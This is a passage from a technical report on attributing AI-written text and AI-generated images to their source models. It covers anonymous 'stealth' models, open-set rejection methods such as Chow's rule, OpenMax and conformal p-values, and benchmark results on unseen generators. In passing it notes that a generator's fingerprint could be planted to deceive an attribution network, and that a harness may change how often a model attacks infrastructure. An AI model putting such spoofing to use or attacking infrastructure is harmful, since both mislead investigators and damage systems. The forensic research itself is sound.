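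To infer training from style, an investigator would need to know how often the classifiers label texts "OpenAI" when the model that wrote them learned from OpenAI's outputs, and how often they do so when it did not. Four unseen models are too few to establish either rate. Microsoft's technical report on phi-4, one of the four, describes GPT-4 as its teacher, yet the classifiers agreed on a family, whether OpenAI's or another, for only 0.7% of phi-4's texts. DeepSeek's match with OpenAI therefore does not establish that it learned from OpenAI's outputs, and the lack of a match would not have ruled that out.

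Other comparisons have matched DeepSeek to different models. *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found its output most similar to Gemini's and Claude's. The paper compared answers to classification questions, such as whether a human or an AI had written a short text. This is weak evidence against a match in prose style, but it shows that no single model is the closest match in every comparison.

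Ko and colleagues found more resemblances of the same kind in 2026, with GPT, Claude and Gemini as the only candidates. Their system matched 90.6% of texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. Claude was the match for 93.8% of texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, 85.2% from Kimi-K2.6 and 84.7% from GLM 5.2. These shares are as high as those for student models with known teachers, and a check against an unadapted base model rejected almost none of the texts. The same check rejected most texts from two smaller models, Falcon3 and Granite, so a strong match isn't automatic. These results make some shared history more plausible for the four models, but Ko and colleagues do not assume that any of them learned from Claude or GPT.

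OpenAI has directly accused DeepSeek of training its AI by distilling American models. It did so in a memo to a US House committee, according to a February 2026 Reuters report cited in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). The accusation may well be true, but settling it would take account records, query logs or DeepSeek's training data. Even if it were confirmed, OpenAI would not be the source of a text that R1 wrote.

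### Anonymous models whose makers came forward

Investigators can also check attributions on public platforms, where developers sometimes release models without naming themselves and identify themselves later. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many developers, calls these stealth models. According to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page, an outside provider that has chosen to stay anonymous developed and runs the model, and OpenRouter only routes requests to it.

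Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026. A week later, Baptista (2026), in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, reported speculation that DeepSeek was secretly testing V4, its next model. People had several reasons for thinking so:

- Hunter Alpha described itself as a Chinese model and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date DeepSeek's chatbot gave;
- its advertised size, a trillion parameters, and its context window of a million tokens matched what people expected of V4;
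- its reasoning style seemed familiar, which the AI engineer Daniel Dewhurst called "probably the strongest signal".

The guess was wrong. On the day of Baptista's report, the phone and car maker Xiaomi said that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. The model had not been released, and neither article mentions anyone having suspected Xiaomi.

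V4 was also unreleased, so outsiders had no samples of it and were comparing Hunter Alpha with DeepSeek's older models and with press rumours about the next one. Several developers can share a language, a cutoff date and a context length, so these clues ruled out far fewer candidates than they seemed to. Reasoning style is more distinctive, but it can carry over when people and methods move between companies. Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's model team, had previously worked on R1 at DeepSeek. That might explain a similarity in style, though neither article establishes that it does.

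Before the announcement, Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, correctly told Baptista that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek V4, because its handling of tokens and its apparent architecture differed from those of DeepSeek's existing systems. He did not name Xiaomi, and he did not need a sample from Xiaomi to reject DeepSeek. This method could also rule out the right developer. If Hunter Alpha had been V4 and DeepSeek had changed both features, Ozkul would have seen the same differences.

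The crowd did better with Ox Alpha, which appeared on 20 August 2026. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reported in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) that the most popular guess was the GLM family from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. People pointed to the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), error messages from the reasoning mode and some habits of output. But Сизов (2026), in *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha*, found one website that had first favoured GLM and then suggested an unreleased Microsoft model, one Reddit post whose writer insisted that Ox Alpha could not be Chinese, and another whose writer was highly confident that it was. On 26 August Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash (ChinaTechNews, *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model*, 2026).

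Ox Alpha was an unreleased version too, but people could sample earlier GLM models, so its family was in the reference set. The clues, a tokenizer and the wording of an error message, were also more specific. Both depend on a developer's engineering choices, so another company is less likely to match them by accident than a cutoff date or a long context window. They are still not proof, because a company can reuse another's open tokenizer or serving software.

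People who judge a model by its style seem drawn to the best-known names. When another anonymous model, Union Alpha, appeared in September, AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！* quoted a user who thought it talked like GPT, while others placed it in the GLM family. In Ko and colleagues' three-family test, GPT was the most frequent match for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.7 and four open-weight models from other developers, so sounding like GPT is poor evidence that OpenAI made a model.

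Other makers have also confirmed that unidentified models were theirs. Z.ai confirmed within five days that February's Pony Alpha was part of its GLM-5 system. April's Elephant Alpha turned out to be Ling-2.6-flash, from the Chinese company Ant, and Alibaba acknowledged a video generator called HappyHorse after it had topped a public ranking. These cases cannot provide an error rate because nobody recorded all the guesses. Conditions for identifying the source were also much better than after an attack, because anyone could question the models for free and the makers wanted the publicity from revealing them.

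## How can a method answer "none of these"?

A method can answer "none of these" only if it uses a measure that can be low for every candidate at once. Softmax probabilities cannot all be low, because they add up to one. Classifiers that could withhold an answer existed long before researchers considered missing candidates, but they were designed to do so when the known candidates were too closely matched to choose between.

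### Declining because the candidates are too close

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for declining, which follows from comparing two costs. Let p be the probability of the best candidate, C_e the cost of naming the wrong one and C_r the cost of declining. A correct answer costs nothing. Naming the best candidate then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_e, and declining always costs C_r. Declining is cheaper when (1 − p)C_e > C_r, which gives the rule

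decline if p < 1 − C_r/C_e.

If accusing the wrong company is 20 times as bad as leaving the case open, the investigator should name a candidate only if the probability that it is responsible is at least 95%. If it is five times as bad, 80% is enough. The investigator doesn't need to know the probability exactly. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, when the threshold is 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

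Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, explains that the rule is optimal in that no other rule with the same error rate declines to name a candidate less often. This holds if the probabilities are right. When a classifier has only estimated them from training data, a separate threshold for each candidate can do better.

Chow also found a way to calculate the error rate from the refusals alone. Write t for C_r/C_e, r(t) for the share of cases declined and e(t) for the share named wrongly. Cases exactly at the bar have an error probability of t, so letting in a few more of them adds t errors per case. Summing these additions gives

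e(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds − t·r(t).

An investigator who never learns the true sources can still use Chow's formula to estimate the error rate, but both the formula and the rule itself are correct only if the author is A, B or C. Suppose that D wrote all 400 rent emails, and that the classifier gives A a probability of 99.3% for each. With a bar of 95%, it declines none of them, and Chow's formula gives an error rate of 0.7%. The real error rate is 100%, because it attributes every email to A.

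Calibration, which adjusts the probabilities to match the error rates seen on known sources, does not help. *MetaMax* (2022) notes that conventional calibration methods all assume a closed set, and cites work in which they performed poorly on an open set.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call Chow's kind of refusal *ambiguity rejection* and refusal because a sample is unlike the training data *novelty rejection*. A classifier that has learned only what separates the candidates supports only ambiguity rejection, because it hasn't learned what ordinary samples look like. A model of how often each kind of sample occurs allows novelty rejection but usually can't choose between candidates. A joint model of samples and sources allows both kinds of rejection, but building one takes very large training sets or strong assumptions when each sample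 has many features.

One approach is to add "other" to the list of candidates and train on examples of it. Dalitz objects that nobody can estimate what an unknown class looks like from training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Similarly, an "other" class built from last year's AI models should work for new models that resemble them, but may miss a new model that resembles a known candidate.

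### Limiting what each candidate can claim

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first formally defined the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They observed that an ordinary classifier assigns every possible sample to one of its known classes, even in regions where it has no training data. A classifier trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds may label a raccoon "dog" because the raccoon falls on the dog side of the boundary.

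They called the danger *open space risk*. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier recognises a sample as the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, meaning the region far from any known sample, and S a large region that contains both O and the training samples. Then

open space risk = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

which is the share of the class's claimed territory that lies far from any evidence for it.

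In a simple example, the only feature is dashes per thousand words. A's samples have 8 to 12, B's have 1 to 4, and a closed-set classifier labels everything above 6 "A". If texts can have up to 60 dashes, the region labeled "A" is 54 wide. If "far" means more than 2 dashes from the range of A's samples, the part from 14 to 60 is open space, and the risk is 46/54, or 85%. An upper limit of 15 cuts the risk to 1/9, or 11%. Scheirer and colleagues' own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary in much this way.

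Tightening the limits too much would exclude genuine texts from A. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the open space risk plus a weighted measure of the errors on training data. They let the user decide what counts as "far". No limit on open space will exclude D if D, like A, writes about 10 dashes per thousand words.

They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

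Openness is 32% when three models are sampled, all of them suspects, and ten systems could have written the emails. It rises to 99% with 100,000 possible systems. The measure counts the missing systems but does not reflect how similar they are to the suspects. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that the choice of missing classes affected performance much more than openness did.

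### Scores for familiarity

Most practical methods reduce a sample to one number and attribute the sample to no candidate when that number is too low. In the table, s_k is the classifier's raw score for candidate k, z is the set of features it extracts from the sample, and μ_k is the average of those features for candidate k. Σ describes how the features usually vary, and p_k(x) is the probability of the sample under k's profile.

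| Score | Formula | Why it might work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | max P(k) | A familiar sample should have a clear winner | An unfamiliar one can have a clear winner too |
| Top raw score | max s_k | It keeps the overall level, which softmax discards | Training may not give that level any meaning |
| Margin | best s_k − second-best s_k | A familiar sample should win by a wide gap | A fine-tune can win by the same gap as its parent |
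| Distance | −min (z − μ_k)Σ⁻¹(z − μ_k)ᵀ | Samples from a new source should lie far from every average | The features may not capture what is new |
| Absolute likelihood | max log p_k(x) | A new source should fit every profile badly | Some texts are probable under almost any profile |

The Mahalanobis distance in the fourth row measures how far a sample lies from each average relative to the usual spread. If A averages 10 dashes with a standard deviation of 1, a text with 16 dashes has a squared distance of 36 from A.

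The choice of score can decide the answer. A method based on confidence would attribute the rent email in the previous section to A, which had a probability of 99.3%. But the email's log-likelihood was −410, so if nearly all of A's own texts of that length have a log-likelihood above −340, a method based on absolute likelihood would answer "none of these".

Likelihood can be a poor test of whether a sample came from an unknown source, though it seems to be the natural choice. An investigator needs to compare the sample's probability under the known sources with its probability under the unknown ones, and the second probability is unavailable. As a result, a more accurate model of the known sources can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with known samples that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown samples that follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the known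 samples gives −2 and +2 the same likelihood, though the unknown source produces +2 far more often, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, ranks samples only by how low they are and reaches 0.92.

*OpenMax*, from Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, combines distance with confidence. It takes a finished classifier and replaces the softmax step:

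1. For each known class, average the raw scores of the training examples that the classifier got right. Each average is a list with one score per class, so it records that sharks, for example, usually score fairly high on "whale" as well.
2. Measure how far those examples lie from their average, and fit a curve (a Weibull distribution) to the largest distances, which shows how far out a genuine example can be.
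3. For a new sample, use the curve to calculate W_k, which is near 0 if the sample is at an ordinary distance from class k and near 1 if it is farther out than almost any genuine example.
4. Reduce the score of each leading class from v_k to v_k(1 − r_k·W_k), where r_k is a weight that shrinks for lower-ranked classes. Add up everything removed and make it the score of a new class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the classes, including "unknown". Refuse if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

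Suppose A, B and C have raw scores of 8, 3 and 1. Softmax gives A a probability of 99%. If the sample is so far from A's average that r·W is 0.9, A keeps 0.8 of its score and the other 7.2 goes to "unknown". If we leave B and C unchanged for simplicity, softmax now gives "unknown" 98%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from 1,000 known categories, 15,000 from categories the network had never seen, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. It did well on the fooling images because their makers raise the score of one class without reproducing the usual pattern of scores across the others.

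Close relatives of a known class usually weren't rejected. An unfamiliar species of shark produces much the same pattern as a familiar one, and Bendale and Boult say their system is unlikely to reject such variants. Livne and colleagues, using a different score, had the same problem with fine-tuned image generators.

### Setting the threshold

Whatever the score, the usual procedure for choosing the threshold τ is the same:

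1. Collect samples from every system in the reference set, and hold some of them back.
2. Build the classifier or the profiles from the rest.
3. Calculate the familiarity score of each held-back sample.
4. Set τ so that 95% of these scores are at or above it. With 200 held-back samples, τ is the eleventh-lowest score.
5. Score the sample from the incident. If the score is below τ, answer "none of these". Otherwise, name the best match.

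This sets the share of known-source samples that the method wrongly rejects at about 5%, provided the conditions of the incident resemble those of sampling. The method could wrongly accept anywhere from 0% to 100% of samples from unknown sources, because no step uses a sample from one.

Li and colleagues measured how often 14 image classifiers accepted images from several unfamiliar sets. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, scores based on confidence accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse. It was right on 96.3% of familiar examples, yet it accepted over 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar collection and over 92% from another. A random score would accept 95%. The test was hard because one of the collections involves nearly the same task as the training data, but an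 investigator trying to recognise a new version of a known model faces a similar problem.

The 95% acceptance rate can also be an average of very different rates for the known systems. If the method accepts 99% of A's samples, 99% of B's and 87% of C's, the average is 95%, but the method wrongly rejects C's samples far more often than the others'. Setting a separate threshold for each system fixes this. An accepted sample can still be attributed to the wrong system, because a text from A can pass the threshold and match B best.

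It would help to test the threshold on samples from systems deliberately left out of the reference set. The rate measured in this test applies to sources like the ones left out. Bendale and Boult used some unfamiliar images to tune OpenMax, but they call this a rough adjustment because nobody can optimise a threshold over all possible unknowns.

### Testing each candidate separately

An investigator can also test separately whether each candidate could have produced the text, rather than comparing the candidates with each other. The candidates' scores then don't have to add up to one, so all of them can be low. If the tests rule out every candidate, the result is "none of these". If two candidates remain, the evidence can't separate them.

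A *conformal p-value* gives each of these tests a known error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to the general problem of spotting samples that don't belong. To test candidate k, the investigator takes n samples from k that played no part in building its profile and calculates their familiarity scores. For an incident sample x,

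p_k = (1 + number of those n samples that score no higher than x) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 199 samples from each of A, B and C. Two of A's score as low as the rent email, and none of B's or C's do. The p-values are 3/200 for A and 1/200 for B and C, so a test at the 5% level rules out all three. With fewer than 19 samples from a candidate, the smallest possible p-value is above 5%, so the test can't rule that candidate out.

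If k is the source, the chance that p_k is at or below 5% is at most 5%. This is because the incident sample then comes from the same process as the other 199, so its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 200 (leaving ties aside) and has a 10 in 200 chance of being among the lowest ten. This holds for any score, but with a poor one the test rules out almost no candidates.

Only one candidate can be the true source, so the chance of wrongly clearing it stays at 5% however many candidates the investigator tests. The chance of falsely implicating a system grows with each candidate added. If D's texts have a 10% chance of passing each candidate's test and the tests are independent, at least one of three candidates will remain 27% of the time, and at least one of 30 will remain 96% of the time. A longer list is more likely to include the true source, but it is also more likely to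 produce a false match when the source is missing.

A p-value of p_A = 0.40 means that roughly 40% of A's own texts look at least as unusual as this one, not that A has a 40% chance of being the author. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) adds a direct test of whether the source is new, using Good–Turing estimation, which a later section explains.

Bates and colleagues also point out that the 5% is an average over all the sets of calibration samples that an investigator might have drawn. With 199 samples, the true rate for a particular set will typically be between about 3.5% and 6.5%, but it can be higher for an unlucky set. They offer adjusted p-values that hold for a chosen share of investigators, such as 95%, but these rule out fewer systems.

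The other limit matters when there are many incident samples, such as the 400 rent emails. Fisher's method, a standard formula for combining p-values, assumes that the tests are independent, but these tests aren't, because they share the same calibration samples. Bates and colleagues show that when there are three times as many test samples as calibration samples, the method's nominal 5% error rate becomes 20.5%. An investigator with 400 emails and 133 calibration texts would have that ratio, and would be about four times as likely to clear the real author as the nominal rate implies.

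Sometimes investigators only need to know whether one particular system was responsible, as when a company wants to know whether its own generator made an image. In *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026) train a classifier to separate images made by DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator, from those of a few other sources. They then continue training on unlabelled images from the web, treating them all as coming from other sources. A few may be from DALL·E 3, so the training also keeps the loss (a measure of error) on the labelled images to about twice its original level. This improved results on generators missing from the labelled data, including Midjourney and Firefly. The method does not guarantee an error rate, and web images offer little help with a model that its developer has kept private.

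### How a changed prompt or harness breaks the guarantee

The conformal guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the incident sample in with the calibration samples must not change their joint probability. Independent samples from one model meet this condition when they share the same mix of prompts, settings and harness, but incident samples seldom meet it.

Suppose A wrote the rent emails and the operator asked for them in rhyme, but the investigator's calibration texts from A are ordinary business letters. Nearly every rhyming email will score lower than nearly every letter, so p_A will be close to its minimum and the investigator will wrongly rule out A. The 5% guarantee applies only to A writing business letters like those in the calibration sample.

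A changed harness can likewise cause the test to rule out the true source, since OpenAI's production harness could make a model attack infrastructure far less often. Conversely, if calibration samples come from many different tasks, their scores may vary so widely that the test can't rule out any candidate.

The best remedy is to collect new calibration samples under the conditions of the incident, with the same kind of task, language, length, tools and instructions. *ConfHit* (2026) also mentions statistical remedies that extend conformal p-values to cases where the inputs have changed. These give more weight to the calibration samples that most resemble the new conditions, which requires knowing how the conditions differ. An investigator who has never seen the prompt can only guess at the differences, and weighting won't help if no calibration sample resembles the incident.

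### Do more accurate classifiers also reject better?

Vaze and colleagues argue that classifiers that are better at telling known categories apart are also better at detecting unknown ones. They trained classifiers on some of the categories in standard image collections, kept the others as unknowns, and compared accuracy on the known categories with the AUROC for telling known from unknown. The correlation was 0.95. Some of that must come from differences between the collections, since handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from other digits. But the relationship also appeared when many different networks were tested on the same task using the much larger ImageNet collection. There the correlation was 0.88 for unknown categories that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that did not. Within one family of networks, the correlation was at least 0.99.

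They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training and better data augmentation (altering the training images to add variety), and used its top raw score to reject unknowns. This simple method beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. Their explanation is that more accurate classifiers tend to have better-calibrated confidence and so should be less sure about samples from a new category.

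That explanation is weaker than the results because, as Li and colleagues argue, good calibration on known categories does not determine a classifier's confidence on unknown ones. A network that has learned to separate cats from dogs may be confident that an aeroplane is one of them, since its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes animals from aircraft. A confidence score measures doubt about which label to choose, and a distance score measures whether the extracted features are unusual. Neither directly measures whether the sample came from a new source, and Li and colleagues conclude that common detectors measure the wrong thing.

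Their experiments show both kinds of score failing:

- Images that fit several known categories made classifiers about as unsure as unknown images did. The AUROC for separating the two groups was only around 0.6.
- A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks barely recognised dogs as new. Its distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, because it had learned no features that separate dogs from cats.
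- Choosing the most useful features for a particular set of unknowns raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for one set made detection worse on others, and nobody can choose them without samples of the unknowns.

Detection improved slowly as models got larger. Li and colleagues estimated the best possible result by training a detector on features from both known and unknown images, which no real investigator could do. Even with the largest network they tried, the detector's AUROC on a hard test was below 0.95.

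These findings are compatible with the correlation. Vaze and colleagues showed that rejection tends to improve with accuracy, but it can remain poor, as Li and colleagues found. An investigator choosing between two classifiers of the same type has reason to prefer the more accurate one, but shouldn't treat its accuracy as a sign that it will recognise when a source is new. The Copyleaks classifiers were 99.88% accurate when they agreed, yet all three assigned most of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI. A later section describes another counterexample, involving browser agents.

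Li and colleagues' argument is also strongest where unknown sources resemble known ones. They accept that training on a wide range of classes generally helps. Livne and colleagues trained an image classifier only to tell known generators apart, and it still rejected many generators it had not seen.

### When rejection cannot be learned

More samples from the known systems will not always be enough to detect an unknown one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) set out when they are enough in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 paper. They call detection *learnable* if some algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible error rate, given enough samples from the known sources, whatever the unknown source turns out to be.

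If known and unknown sources can produce the same outputs, detecting the unknown ones is not learnable in general. Suppose a known candidate, A, and an unknown system, D, write identically. A method can avoid all errors on A's texts by always answering "A", or on D's texts by always refusing, but no method can do both. If D wrote 30% of the texts, always answering "A" is wrong 30% of the time and always refusing is wrong 70% of the time. If D wrote 70%, always refusing is the better choice. The investigator has the same samples from A in both cases, so can't use them to choose between the two methods.

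The difficulty can remain even if the sources never overlap. A finite number of samples from A shows some of what A can write but not the limits of its range. A text that falls in a gap between the samples could be an unusual one from A or a typical one from D. Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable for classifiers that have limited flexibility and can take infinitely many different inputs. This is surprising because limited flexibility normally makes ordinary classification learnable.

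They also found that detection is learnable with a sufficiently flexible classifier if the number of possible samples is finite and sources do not overlap. Texts of limited length meet the first condition, but there are so many possible texts that this helps little in practice. For a fixed collection of known sources, detection requires one classifier that performs nearly as well as possible on the known sources and on every unknown source that might appear with them. This is plausible when the unknown sources look clearly different from the known ones, but much less so when they include fine-tunes of the suspects.

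*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of samples needed depend on the sources. OOD detection then becomes learnable in several cases where it wasn't before, though in some it remains unlearnable even when the sources never overlap. This would help an investigator less than it seems, because someone who doesn't know the unknown source may be unable to tell when they have enough samples.

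### Why AUROC is not enough

All these results concern what a method can achieve in principle or on average. At any single threshold, two methods with the same AUROC can behave very differently. Take two hypothetical detectors:

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unknown-source samples accepted when τ accepts 95% of known-source ones | 75% | 19% |
| Known-source samples accepted when τ accepts 1% of unknown-source ones | 80% | 5% |

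X gives 80% of known-source samples higher scores than any unknown-source sample, but separates the remaining 20% from unknown-source samples no better than chance. Y gives 80% of unknown-source samples lower scores than any known-source sample, but the remaining 20% are spread across the whole range of known-source scores. Y is much better at the usual 95% threshold, but for an investigator who must almost never accuse an innocent system, X is good and Y is nearly useless.

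AUROC also ignores whether the method names the right system. A detector could separate known from unknown sources perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and then confuse A with B half the time. The *open-set classification rate* (OSCR) curve includes both kinds of error. For each threshold τ, it plots

- the correct classification rate: the share of known-source samples that the method accepts and attributes to the right system;
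- against the false acceptance rate: the share of unknown-source samples that it accepts.

Lowering τ moves the method along the curve, from refusing everything to accepting everything. When it accepts everything, its correct classification rate equals its closed-set accuracy, which is the curve's maximum. An investigator can choose the highest false acceptance rate they can tolerate and read off the curve how many known sources the method would still identify.

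Researchers often report only the area under this curve, which averages over thresholds just as AUROC does. Livne and colleagues, who used the margin as their score, got an average area of 0.875 across five random choices of which ten generators to treat as unseen. Their closed-set accuracy was 95.8%, so even perfect rejection could not have raised the average above about 0.958. The best of the five choices reached 0.918, with the same method and number of known generators, because its unseen generators happened to be easier to recognise.

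## How often are unseen sources recognised from text, images and speech?

Methods that identify known sources with more than 95% accuracy are much less reliable at recognising unseen ones. In the tests designed to measure this, methods labelled between about half and nine-tenths of samples from unseen sources as "none of these". The rate for individual unseen systems ranged from 2% to 100%, so an average doesn't reliably predict the result in any particular case.

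### Images

The most detailed results for images come from Livne and colleagues' method, Raw-Patch Attribution. They trained its small neural network on 750 images from each of 27 open and commercial generators in the OpenFake collection. It identified the right generator for 95.0% of new images, compared with 57.3% for the best of four earlier methods. In about 85% of its errors, it confused two generators from the same family or neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

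To test rejection, they trained the network on 17 of the generators, held out the other ten, and repeated this with five random choices. The AUROC was 0.896. They also set a threshold that accepted 95% of images from known generators, and measured how many images it rejected from each generator they had held out:

| Family | Share of images rejected when the generator was unseen |
|---|---|
| Imagen | Imagen 4: 99%; Imagen 3: 64% |
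| Stable Diffusion 3 | SD 3.5: 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | DreamShaper: 88%; SD 1.5: 82% |
| Ideogram | Ideogram 3: 88% |
| GPT Image | GPT Image 1: 77% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | SD 2.1: 67% |
| Flux | Flux 1.1 Pro: 84%; seven others: 46% to 55% |
| Midjourney | Midjourney 7: 69%; Midjourney 6: 3% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | Base model: 41%; four fine-tunes: 37%, 26%, 18% and 8% |
| Grok | Grok 2: 13% |
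| DALL·E | DALL·E 3: 3% |

The threshold rejected an average of 52% of the images across all 50 cases (ten generators in each of five draws). The method attributed the other 48% to generators that had not made them. Eight of the individual rates come from a single draw and could change with a different choice of known generators.

Fine-tunes of known families were hard to reject, those of SDXL most of all, because the network recognises a generator by traces in its images. Generators that share base weights or an autoencoder, the component that turns a model's internal representation into pixels, leave related traces. Livne and colleagues located these traces by filtering the images in a 25-generator test. The network was still 46.1% accurate without the lower half of the frequency range, which carries most of the visible content, but only 13.8% accurate without the upper half, which carries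 fine texture.

Livne and colleagues then added the fine texture from a Stable Diffusion 1.5 image to a real photograph, a plain grey field and another generator's image. At full strength, the network attributed all three to Stable Diffusion 1.5. A fine-tune can therefore greatly change the faces, lighting or subject matter and still match its parent if the texture survives. The experiment also suggests that someone could deliberately plant a generator's fingerprint in an image, though they did not test the network against such deception.

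Shared ancestry does not explain every result in the table. The threshold rejected more than 80% of images from the two Stable Diffusion 1 generators that Livne and colleagues held out, even though a third member of that family was among the known generators in every draw. It also rejected 69% of Midjourney version 7's images when version 6 was known and version 7 unseen, but only 3% of version 6's images when version 7 was known and version 6 unseen. An investigator who has sampled only the older version of a product may therefore be better able to detect the unseen version than one who has sampled only the newer, although two versions of one product are weak evidence for a general rule.

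DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 are harder to explain because neither is obviously related to another generator in the collection. (OpenAI also makes GPT Image 1, but Livne and colleagues treat it as a separate family.) The network confidently assigned most of the two generators' images to known generators, but the published results do not show which ones. In another experiment, the researchers used the network's features to group unlabelled images from ten unseen generators, and DALL·E 3's images formed a clean group of their own. The features therefore distinguish DALL·E 3 from other unseen generators, but they may not distinguish it from the known ones, so a score based on distance might also have failed to reject its images.

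An investigator who can get samples from a new generator can quickly retrain a network to recognise most of its images. Livne and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer to cover ten generators it had not seen, which took about two minutes. The network then attributed 85.1% of those generators' images correctly, while accuracy on the original 17 generators fell from 95.8% to 93.3%.

Testing whether one particular generator made an image is easier. Thieu and colleagues trained their DALL·E 3 classifier on only 200 of its images and 201 from three other generators. The classifier had an AUROC of about 0.93 against both Midjourney and Adobe's Firefly, neither of which was in the labelled data, and 0.86 against SDXL. Adding unlabelled web images raised these figures to 0.94, 0.94 and 0.90, but the added images included some from all three generators. Thieu and colleagues also cite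 OpenAI's figures for its internal DALL·E 3 detector, which wrongly flagged about 5–10% of images from other AI models. OpenAI can therefore tell fairly well whether DALL·E 3 made an image, but an investigator without DALL·E 3 samples would attribute nearly all of its images to another generator.

### Text

Text studies more often test new versions of known models than new sources. Ko and colleagues built the largest recent test of this kind, a benchmark called MAABench. It contains 228,520 AI-written texts, most 90 to 220 words long, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Their text classifier ATLAS, described in earlier sections, adapts an open language model to each family's writing, then compares how well the five adapted versions predict a new text.

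ATLAS and nine earlier methods were trained on the oldest of four versions in each model family. For GPT, they were trained on GPT-5 and tested on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-terra. The training texts were news stories, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews, and the new domains were patent abstracts and forum questions.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Four best earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
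| Same versions, same domains | 99.7% | 99.5–99.6% |
| Same versions, new domains | 98.0% | 94.7–95.3% |
| New versions, same domains | 84.3% | 70.2–72.0% |
| New versions, new domains | 74.3% | 63.3–65.3% |

A new version reduced accuracy far more than a new subject did, and accuracy generally fell further with each later release. The errors were also uneven. In the hardest test, one trained copy of ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude. Each family had the same number of texts, so at least 43% of the texts that ATLAS attributed to Claude came from other families. An attribution to Claude was therefore less reliable than an accuracy of 74% suggests.

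The true family is always one of the five, so none of these figures measures rejection. Ko and colleagues come closest to measuring it in a side experiment with only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidates, where they rejected a text if the unadapted model predicted it best. This rule rejected 68.2% of Falcon3's texts and 74.6% of Granite's, but at most 1.5% of those from any of 12 recent models by other developers.

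Taken as a false acceptance rate, that is at least 98.5% for each of the 12. This does not show the best ATLAS could do, because the experiment tested which family each model resembles, and nobody tuned the rule to recognise unknown sources. The results also leave out how many texts from the known families the rule accepts. But they do show that beating a generic language model is a very weak test of authorship, because recent AI models have a lot in common.

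The resemblances also change between releases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts mostly matched GPT, but ATLAS divided those of the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 among GPT (42%), Gemini (31%) and Claude (28%). MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts mostly matched Claude, while 56% of MiniMax-M3's matched GPT. Even if an unsampled developer's models have tended to resemble Claude, an investigator can't assume that the next one will.

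Distilled models remain a particular hazard, because matching a distilled model (the student) to its teacher's family can implicate a company whose model was not involved. The rejection rule caught only 0.6% to 30.2% of each student's texts, with the highest rates for the two students of GPT, at 10.6% and 30.2%.

Ko and colleagues also tested ATLAS on OpenTuringBench, which La Cava and Tagarelli released in 2025. It covers seven open models of 3.8 to 10.7 billion parameters and has no unknown source either. ATLAS scored 99.8% on news articles like those it had trained on and 95.7% on essays, where the best earlier method scored 62.2%. When models revised or continued human writing, its score fell to 41.9%, still the best of the ten methods. An investigator can therefore expect less reliable attribution when a person and a model wrote a text together.

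One of the benchmark's tests replaces the small Llama and Qwen models with versions of about 70 billion parameters. ATLAS scored 99.7% on it because the benchmark counts the small model's label as the right answer for the larger version. That is reasonable if the investigator needs to identify only the model family, but every such answer is a false acceptance if they need the exact model.

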